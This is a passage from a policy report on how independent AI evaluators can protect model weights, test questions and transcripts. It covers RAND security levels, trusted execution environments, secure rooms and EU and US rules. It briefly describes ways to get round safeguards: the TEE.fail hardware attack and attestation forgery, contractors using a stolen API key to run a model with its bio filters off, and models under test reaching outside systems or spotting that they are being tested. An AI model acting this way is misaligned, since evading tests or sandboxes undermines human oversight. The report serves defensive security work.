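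Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that neither company was fully at SL3. She says improvement would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models, which helps explain why competing companies have not adopted them.

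Some specialists therefore want the government to take more responsibility. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that it should stop treating the companies' security as a private business decision. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach the top of the scale he helped create.

### A cap on outgoing data

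At SL4, RAND recommends a hardware limit on how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. The SL5 Standard puts a similar limit around each weight enclave as a last defence. A slow physical link still limits an intruder who controls the software and could switch off a software limit.

The time needed to steal data over a link is the data's size divided by the link's speed. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte (10¹² bytes). At 1 MB (10⁶ bytes) per second, copying them takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 10 kB per second, it takes 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

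| Data | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 10 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| Weights compressed to a quarter | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| An archive of transcripts | 10 GB | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| The most useful transcripts | 10 MB | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |

Caps protect a model's weights far better than they protect audit data. The slower cap gives the developer years to notice a theft of the weights, but less than two weeks to notice the theft of a whole archive of transcripts. A thief also needs nearly all of the weights to have a working model, but a single transcript may contain the result a spy wants.

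These times assume that the thief uses the link's full capacity. A thief who used only a tenth of it, to hide among legitimate traffic, would need about 32 years for the weights and 116 days for the archive. A thief can shorten the theft of the weights by storing each number in four bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality. The developer also has to count every outbound link, because ten links of 10 kB per second let data out ten times as fast as one.

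A cap as low as 10 kB per second might suit a research enclave, but it would be far too low for a public service. If 10,000 customers each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out 2 MB per second. A thief who took over all that capacity could copy a terabyte in less than six days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. They may have had different systems in mind, which would help explain the disagreement.

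A network cap cannot stop people from remembering what they read. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models, notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some secrets. It identifies 44 ways to obtain such know-how and proposes five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. These levels are a better model for much of an evaluator's audit data, because people have to read, discuss and write about it.

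### Which level for keys, transcripts and weights

RAND's levels apply to systems, so an evaluator can use different levels for different material. RAND has not assigned levels to evaluators' data, but the following assignments would be reasonable.

| Material | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for public models; unpublished results about them | SL2 | The developer can cancel the key, and the results reveal little that customers can't find out |
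| Keys for unreleased models, models without safeguards or hidden reasoning | SL3, with strict limits set by the developer | Criminals can resell access, and an insider can lend it |
| Transcripts from unreleased models | SL3 | Nobody can cancel a stolen copy |
| Unfixed weaknesses, hazardous biological results, details of training | SL4 if possible | A state would have a strong reason to want them |
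| Weights of a frontier model | SL4 or SL5 | A thief would have the model permanently |

Losing a key can be serious even when the thief gets nothing else. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from Anthropic's August risk report that appears to be the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

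Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. An evaluator's key needs to expire soon and have a tight usage limit because, although a key can be cancelled quickly, its theft may take time to discover. Those limits also reduce what a state could gain by getting past SL3 defences, although a spy might learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions.

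Stolen transcripts can't be cancelled, but many lose value over time. A secret release date is worthless once the model is out, and a weakness matters much less after the developer fixes it. An evaluator can therefore reduce the protection it needs by deleting old material or moving it offline. This works less well for details of a training method, which a competitor may be able to use for years.

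A state that wanted a frontier model badly enough could mount an OC5 operation against an evaluator that held the weights. If developers are at or below SL3, a small evaluator is unlikely to be more secure, and its copy of the weights would give thieves a second target. The evaluator should avoid receiving a copy where it can, for example by working through a secure enclave on the developer's machines.

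### Could thirty people reach SL3?

METR had about 30 staff when accountants examined its security controls in 2025. An organisation of that size can buy or configure much of SL2, including hardware login keys, encrypted disks, automatic updates and outside reviews. Staffing is harder, because RAND expects qualified security people to be available at all times. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays, which would be a sixth of METR's staff.

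An evaluator can save money by having employees on call at night or hiring a company to watch its alerts. But that company may need access to the evaluator's systems, which would make it another supplier an intruder could attack.

SL3 adds the problem of insiders. RAND recommends an insider-threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive actions, and both automated and manual monitoring. In a small organisation, the same person may manage the logins, the logs and the proxy that holds the keys. Someone else must then be able to check that person's work well enough to recognise a theft. RAND also recommends having a well-funded elite team attack the system with knowledge of its design and code, and regularly searching the premises for hidden devices.

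A 30-person evaluator has some advantages over a large developer. If it holds no weights, it doesn't need the many SL3 measures for storing them, and it can rent machines in a cloud provider's guarded data centre. It can also limit access more easily. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to a model's weights, which would be a drastic cut at a big company, but a small evaluator might need only four people on a sensitive project.

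With enough money, such an evaluator could probably bring one small system to SL3, which might include the proxy for unreleased models, the store for their transcripts and the laptops of the few people who use them. Doing the same for every laptop and chat channel seems unrealistic, so staff would have to keep sensitive material inside the small system. The secret transcripts in METR's public database show how easily staff can fail to do that.

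SL4 is probably out of reach for an organisation of this size. RAND calls for audits of the source code of all the hardware in use at this level. It also expects the security team to be able to find zero-days itself and to have experience with intelligence agencies. A nonprofit would have to compete for such people with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are already hiring from American intelligence to counter espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

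### Should an evaluator match the developer?

An evaluator should arguably be as secure as the developer whose secrets it receives, because a thief who finds the developer too difficult can try the evaluator next. RAND's SL3 measures include using suppliers whose security is commensurate with the organisation's own, and its list of attack routes includes vendors with access to information. If a developer at SL3 sends a confidential training document to an evaluator at SL2, an OC3 attacker can steal it from the evaluator despite the developer's better defences.

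The alternative is to base protection on what the evaluator holds. A thief can't get from an evaluator with a limited API key what they could get from the developer's servers. Another RAND report, on enforcing security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, recommends proportionality as a guiding principle. RAND's levels for know-how also start from a particular secret and class of attacker.

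An evaluator's security should generally depend on what it holds rather than match the developer's. Matching would mean guarding a key that expires tonight as carefully as a permanent copy of the model. If developers reached SL5, it would also be unreasonable, because a nonprofit might need a shielded building to read a model's answers. But when both organisations hold the same thing, they should protect it equally well. For example, a description of an unfixed flaw is equally useful to a spy whether it is stolen from the evaluator or the developer.

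The cost of a strict rule would fall most heavily on independent testers. Five security specialists at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, not counting equipment or simulated attacks. METR's donors would have to cover this, and a university group would probably give up testing. With fewer testers, a danger missed by the developer and the remaining evaluators would be more likely to go unnoticed. A developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could also cite the evaluator's security as a respectable reason to end its access.

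Developers could pay for the protection by having evaluators work on their premises or machines. That would save money and reduce the number of copies of the model, but the developer might see every test and decide which code may run. An evaluator checking whether a company has concealed a problem would need a way to keep its questions private from that company.

Governments or donors could instead fund a secure facility for several evaluators to share. Each evaluator would need fewer security staff, and the developer would not control the tests. But if several developers placed unreleased models in one building, a foreign state might consider the facility worth an OC5 operation.

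## Evaluating a model without receiving a copy of it

Intruders can't steal a model's weights from an evaluator that never receives them, so a small evaluator is usually better off testing the model on the developer's systems. This protects the weights but tends to expose the evaluator's test questions, because whoever runs the model can read them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the problem of mutual privacy.

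A mutual privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs something the model's owner wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E is non-empty) and the owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty). Here P_M and P_E are what the owner and the evaluator, respectively, want to hide, and R_M and R_E are what each needs from the other.

The evaluator needs the model's activations, which the developer wants to keep secret. The evaluator, in turn, may want to keep its test questions secret. The developer may not need the questions, but it wants to check that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the questions.

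### Why evaluators hide their tests

If test questions get into a model's training data, a good score may only show that the model has memorised the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. A leak can happen without any intent to cheat, because a log of an evaluator's requests can end up in a training set by accident. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, and kept the fully private set away from the company's API.

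Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering-wheel position, and changed how their engines ran. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need its model to detect a test, because the developer usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Some tests are themselves worth stealing. Questions written by government experts about weapons or hacking may contain dangerous information, and sending them through an API can put a second copy in the developer's logs. A foreign AI company could also use stolen tests to prepare its own model for evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

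Letting the developer see more of an evaluation could make it more effective. After METR's predecessor audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could achieve much of this by giving evaluators more access and information. An evaluator can also discuss its general method with a developer without handing over the questions.

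### Remote access to a model's internals

With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends a prompt and specifies which layers to examine, and the server runs the model and returns the activations from those layers. The evaluator can instead upload a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations, such as a sign that the model has recognised a test. The server then returns only the probe's score.

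Sending the evaluator probe scores instead of raw activations greatly reduces the amount of data a thief could find on the evaluator's laptop. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations per token, and each activation takes up two bytes. The raw activations for a transcript of 5,000 tokens would take up 10 GB, or 2 MB per token, while a four-byte score for each token would take up 20 kB in total. The thief would have much less material for reconstructing the model, but the evaluator would also have less to explore, and researchers often need to look at raw activations before they know which probe to build.

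*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators useful signals from inside a model without revealing its weights, along with controls on outgoing data. The interface has yet to be built and tested. Apollo Research wants access to activations and expects such work to take place in isolated environments, but it leaves the technical details to researchers.

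Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers record who connects, which files they open and which operations they run. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, a "clean room" for highly sensitive technical information. In it, the evaluator works on a virtual desktop that runs on a separate part of the network and sends only a picture of the screen to the evaluator's computer. The developer disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the evaluator does except typing passwords.

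The evaluator's computer can be equally restricted. In an Alignment Forum proposal, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest laptops that can only connect to the developer's research system, with no working USB port, printer or external display. If the software detected odd behaviour, the developer could lock the laptop remotely.

Like RAND's cap on outgoing data, screen-only access protects weights far better than findings, because a thief could still photograph the screen. At 3,000 characters per screen and one photograph a second, copying a 30-page transcript would take half a minute, while copying a terabyte of weights would take more than ten years, even if the system displayed them.

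A developer that logs requests to catch intruders can also read the evaluator's tests in those logs. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep a customer's requests, but an evaluator has no obvious way to verify that the promise is kept. The developer could also connect the evaluator to a different version of the model from the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build a statistical signature of the model they test and compare it with that of the public one. This could expose a crude substitution, though a developer that knew the method might find a way around it.

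An evaluator that objects to these conditions has little bargaining power, because the developer can refuse access. The Financial Times reported, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, that in September 2026 Anthropic let comparable American organisations test Mythos 5.1 before release but not the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Better security technology might not have helped the institute, because a developer must agree to any of the arrangements in this section.

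### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to let both sides keep their secrets. Normally, whoever runs a computer can read its memory. A processor with a TEE encrypts the protected part of its memory with a key that it generates each time it starts and doesn't reveal, even to the machine's owner.

The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key. The chip uses this key to sign statements, called attestations, about the software on the machine. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the key so that outsiders can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

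*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete procedure for using a TEE in an evaluation. The steps below follow that procedure, except that step 3 adds Trask and colleagues' precaution against replay.

1. The TEE starts and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the TEE holds the private key that decrypts it.
2. The processor computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs an attestation containing those hashes and the public key.
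3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to. Each also supplies a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The developer encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts its questions and test code. Each side then sends the TEE its data and the key to decrypt it, after encrypting that key so that only the TEE can read it.
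5. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system.
6. The TEE releases one overall result and a signed statement tying it to the exact model and test.

The last statement has roughly the form Sign(H(M), H(C), H(D), R), where M is the model, C the test code, D the questions, R the result and H a hash function. A developer can't later attach the result to another model M′, because H(M′) would be different. If the developer also serves customers from a TEE, the customers can check that they are using the model the evaluator tested.

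A matching hash is useful to the evaluator only if it knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer above the chip's firmware to have a reproducible build, so that anyone can compile the published source code and get a program with the same hash. Someone reading the code could then find a hidden instruction to copy the questions to the developer.

Sometimes the code is secret too, because it reveals the model's design. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if a checker confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list. Adding two arrays of numbers, for instance, is safe because it can't send anything over a network.

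### What the trials achieved

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with data without seeing it, ran a trial in 2024 with the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five entries from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

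Researchers wrote the test using fake versions of both. The two organisations then reviewed and signed the code before sending the real versions to a TEE in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent transferring the data, running the test and delivering the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the run.

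The trial showed that a government body and a developer could agree on a computation and approve each step. It was a weak test of confidentiality, because neither side had a secret at stake and the researchers could see the model's whole architecture.

In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues tested their procedure on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used Amazon's TEE, which ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs and had little memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Its accuracy on general knowledge questions was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

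The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and 202 on the GPU. At those speeds, a million tokens would take more than six days in the TEE and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. In the paper's detailed results, 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU and $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times as much.

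Most of the delay came from using an ordinary processor. With the same number of cores and no TEE, the model generated 2.04 tokens a second, so the TEE reduced speed by only about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expect a system using GPUs with TEE support to have perhaps a fivefold overhead.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve set belonging to the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in the Singaporean context.

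The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. AVERI decrypted the responses and graded them itself.

| Trial | Model | Tests | Overhead | Were the secrets real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
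| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | 5 entries from a biology dataset | Under 5% for the GPU, cited from NVIDIA; 27 minutes of human review and coordination | No |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of 3 benchmarks | About 110 times slower than an unprotected GPU | No |
| Google DeepMind, AVERI and Singapore, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Unreleased safety prompts | Under 5%, cited from NVIDIA | Yes |

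The 2026 trial is an advance, but its guarantees were weaker than the announcement suggests. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's own service checked and signed the attestation.

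Trask and colleagues write that a TEE normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer, and AVERI was hiding its prompts from Google. Google had no evident reason to cheat in a demonstration, but an evaluator that suspected a developer of hiding a problem would want someone else to check the attestation. Most of the people who wrote the technical report work for Google or OpenMined.

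Large models are also harder to protect because they must be spread across many GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB and needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The connections between the GPUs need protection too, and OpenMined warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and it intends to use this work in developing voluntary standards.

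In principle, cryptography could remove the need to rely on a chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. But Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than a TEE, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the existing proposals let the developer see the tests.

### Physical attacks on the processors

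In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack that defeated the memory encryption in TEEs. They placed a small circuit board between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted data passing through it. In June of that year, Schnabl and colleagues had written that a TEE's encrypted memory would thwart "even physical attacks".

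The processors, made by Intel and AMD, encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time. The researchers could therefore recognise repetitions without decrypting anything, and they used these patterns to recover secret keys, including some that Intel's processors use to sign attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000, though the attacker also needed administrator control of the server.

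The researchers also used the stolen keys to bypass NVIDIA's GPU protection, which depends on the main processor being trustworthy. Two other attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on an older type of memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks, and AMD did not plan a fix. That position is defensible for a company that sells chips to guarded data centres. A chip maker can fix many software flaws with an update, and an evaluator can refuse to use a machine without it, but it is much harder to change how processors already in use encrypt their memory.

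Few criminals could fit a circuit board inside a server at a large cloud company, but a state could recruit a technician to do it, tamper with the server before delivery or, on its own territory, order the data centre to let its officers in. A developer worried about states therefore still needs locks and guards even if it uses a TEE.

An attacker can also forge an attestation without touching the server that runs the evaluation, by buying a similar server, extracting its attestation key and signing with that key. They then have to persuade the developer or the evaluator to send its secrets to a machine that only appears to have a TEE.

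It therefore matters who provides the machine. If the evaluator does, a spy who had taken over the evaluator's systems could present a fake TEE to the developer and receive the weights. If the developer does, the weights can stay under its control, and a fake TEE would expose only the tests. An evaluator without its own guarded data centre should let the developer, or a cloud company that both sides trust, host the evaluation. Both sides should also check that the attestation comes from a particular machine in a known building, because a signature from a genuine chip is no longer enough.

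The Google trial used Intel's technology and an NVIDIA GPU, the combination whose security the TEE.fail attack called into question. A year after the attack, Trask and colleagues nevertheless wrote that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. They concede that the system fails if the chips' secrets leak. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked the trial. Google already had the weights, so the prompts were the main secret at risk.

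Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on chips from several makers. This makes a false result less likely, because an attacker would have to break the security of every maker's chip to forge matching results. But it makes theft easier, because breaking the security of any one chip reveals the model and the tests.

### Secure rooms

Governments protect their most sensitive papers in rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Visitors leave their phones and other belongings outside. The room blocks sound and radio signals, staff search it for devices, and guards control the door. People inside can read whatever they have permission to see.

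Volkov and colleagues propose auditing AI models in such secure rooms. They were responding partly to a leak in January 2024, when an employee of a company with early access to a model from the French developer Mistral apparently put it online. They argue that developers might react to leaks by offering evaluators only an API, which is too little for a good audit. In a secure room, an evaluator could work with a model's weights and gradients but would find it very difficult to take a copy.

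*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes reserving a SCIF at the developer's headquarters for the most sensitive material, such as details of new vulnerabilities and the keys that encrypt the weights. Evaluators would use the virtual desktop for less sensitive material.

Volkov and colleagues identify two main drawbacks: the expense of building and maintaining the room, and the inconvenience of working there. They believe the rooms could easily be worth the money in universities and in cities with many AI companies, but give no figures. They also leave open whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, 50% or 90%.

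How much a secure room slows evaluators matters a great deal when time is short. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 before its release. If a secure room had halved their productivity, they would have finished only three or four days' worth of work, and if it had cut their productivity by nine tenths, less than a day's. Evaluators would also find it hard to run METR's kind of test there, with thousands of automated attempts, unless the room were connected to a large computing cluster.

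Sharing rooms could reduce the expense. Volkov and colleagues suggest using rooms that universities already have, or setting up temporary ones. A shared room would have to connect to the developer's computers or run the model on its own, in which case it would hold a copy of the weights and need the protection that weights require. A data centre built to RAND's highly secure design could run the model, but evaluators could not change its software.

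Under this proposal, visitors could not take out phones, drives or paper, but their findings would have to leave the site for there to be a report. The developer could let them write the findings inside and have someone check the text for secrets before releasing it. If the developer's own staff did the checking, they could also remove embarrassing conclusions. It would be better to have a neutral reviewer, or to let the developer delete only listed types of information and require the published report to mark each deletion.

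Visitors searched at the door still remember what they saw, so the room does little against a state that has recruited one of them. It can, however, limit which documents that person sees.

### Cutting the connection to the internet

Evaluators also need to isolate their test environments. In 2026, models under test reached outside systems, and the evaluator Irregular then cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

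Network isolation also makes it harder for an intruder to steal transcripts, because malicious software planted on a test machine can't open a connection to send them out. But isolation makes tests less realistic, since many ordinary tasks involve searching the web or downloading software. Evaluators can provide saved web pages and a local store of approved programs, though a capable model may notice how few sites and programs are available and conclude that it is in a test.

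Attestation can help check that an evaluation began with the right isolation settings, but the evaluator still has to monitor the model afterwards. Trask and colleagues speculate that TEEs could also help with dangerous models, because if a model tried to change its sandbox or its own weights, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But in the system they describe, the processor measures each layer of software as it loads, and they warn elsewhere that an administrator could change the code after the TEE has signed the hash. A change made by a running model might go unnoticed in the same way.

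### What an intruder could still steal from the evaluator

None of these arrangements requires the evaluator to keep a frontier model's weights in its office, but they differ in what else an intruder could find there.

| Arrangement | What an intruder at the evaluator's office could steal | Who can read the tests | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Login tokens, tests, and any transcripts or activations that staff have saved | The evaluator and usually the developer | The intruder can use an employee's open session |
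| TEE | Tests, the evaluator's keys, and any answers that the TEE returns | Only the evaluator, if the hardware and software work as intended | A false or broken TEE |
| Secure room | Approved notes, draft reports, and tests that staff prepared in advance | Depends on who controls the room's computers | What visitors remember or agree to pass on |

Remote access gives an intruder the most to exploit. A state that controlled an employee's laptop could query an unreleased model, and the queries would appear in the developer's logs under the employee's name. If the employee used a virtual desktop, the intruder could still see what the employee saw but would have more difficulty copying it in bulk.

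A TEE gives an intruder less opportunity to experiment if both sides must approve the code before each run. But it does not protect data that has left it. In the 2026 trial, AVERI received the model's responses because it needed to grade them, so anyone who had broken into AVERI's systems could have read them. If the TEE graded the responses and released only a score, there would be much less to steal. The evaluator would then have to trust an automatic grader and could not read a strange answer to find out what went wrong.

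Of the three methods, a secure room leaves the least sensitive material at the evaluator's office, so a spy would do better to recruit someone who visits the room than to hack the evaluator. A secure room suits short examinations of very sensitive material, such as a model's internals or a description of its training. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is more practical for large sets of secret questions, and it is the only one of the three designed to hide those questions from a developer that runs the machine.

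An evaluator can use remote access for everyday tests, a TEE for hazardous questions, and a room for the few documents that would be most damaging to lose.

Even without a copy of the model, the evaluator will eventually hold a list of what it found. If the list includes weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed, it may be the most valuable file the evaluator has. The evaluator could leave the details on the developer's machines until the developer fixes the weaknesses, and take away only a hash of the file. A spy could learn almost nothing from the hash, but the evaluator could use it later to show whether the developer had altered the findings.

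## What rules, commitments and contracts require of evaluators' security

The European Union expects outside evaluators to have suitable information security but doesn't define it. The main American commitment on outside audits doesn't mention evaluators' security. Most of a private evaluator's security duties therefore come from its contract with the developer, which the public rarely sees. Developers can accept very little protection or demand so much that hardly any evaluator qualifies.

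### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, termed models "with systemic risk", to evaluate those models and maintain adequate cybersecurity for them and the physical infrastructure they run on. It doesn't define what level of security is adequate.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it must show its compliance another way.

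A company that signs the Code must normally have qualified independent evaluators assess its models. According to a Future of Life Institute summary (2025), the company must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their own interpretation, and a developer could defend giving much less than full access to a model's internals.

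Under the Code, evaluators qualify only if they have suitable expertise and security and agree to keep commercial secrets. The Future of Life Institute calls the security protocols "strict", but the Code doesn't specify which protocols an evaluator needs. So a university group with encrypted laptops and an organisation with METR's proxy and monitoring could both claim to qualify, and a developer could reject either.

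This vagueness could let a developer avoid outside evaluation. A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer makes the first judgement about who is qualified, so it could reject every applicant as insecure and then rely on the second exemption. The Commission could challenge that decision, but it would have no agreed standard for judging the evaluators.

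### Which attackers a developer must plan for

The Code requires each developer to set a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code doesn't explicitly list states, so each developer initially decides whether it expects attacks by them. A company whose models Chinese developers have copied on an industrial scale would find it hard to argue that it doesn't.

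An earlier draft of the Code, from March 2025, required protection equivalent to at least SL3 on RAND's scale, and described the attackers as well-resourced but not state-level. The final version dropped the reference to RAND, so a developer can now be expected to do more than SL3 for a very capable model, but a regulator can no longer point to a fixed minimum.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the developer's duty as preventing unauthorised release, access and theft throughout a model's life. A spy who used an evaluator's stolen key to run an unreleased model would be gaining unauthorised access, so developers have a reason to check how evaluators store their keys. The duty less clearly covers the theft of transcripts or a list of unfixed weaknesses, because the thief would obtain information about the model without accessing the model itself.

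### Evaluations by the Commission

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request access to models.

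The Act's confidentiality rules are firmer. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Everyone involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they learn. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for these evaluations, including how experts are selected, to further Commission rules.

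A developer can't easily use security as an excuse to refuse the European Commission the access it requests for an evaluation, because the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Private evaluators have no comparable power when a developer turns down their requests.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page document describes four layers of controls. The first is the controls on the models themselves. An internal team then checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and a committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

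The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a clause that requires companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls are operating as intended. None of the four layers sets requirements for the auditor's own security, ownership or staff vetting.

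The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. They are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

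Under the Accord, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards, so it can't rely on those standards when choosing its auditor. The standards also concern the company's controls on its models, such as those meant to stop a model from hacking into other systems. A company could add rules for protecting what its auditor receives, but the Accord doesn't call for them.

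The companies had 28 days between the meeting and the first deadline, too little time for a new auditor to obtain a Type 2 SOC 2 report. The deadline will probably favour large accounting firms and evaluators that already work with developers. A company that wanted a different auditor could still meet the deadline as written by signing the contract in December and withholding sensitive access until the auditor had passed a security check.

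Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the criticism is correct. Desai mainly worries that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The missing definitions also matter for espionage, because a company could hire an auditor without finding out who ultimately owns it or who will have access to the files.

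Asking an auditor only to name its parent company would not be enough, because a state could buy into the auditor through a shell company. MiniMax used one to set up its proxy service. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes control through an intermediary in its definition of how companies are related. A rule on auditors' ownership could use a similar test.

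### Proposals in Congress

Three major federal proposals would go further than the Accord, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

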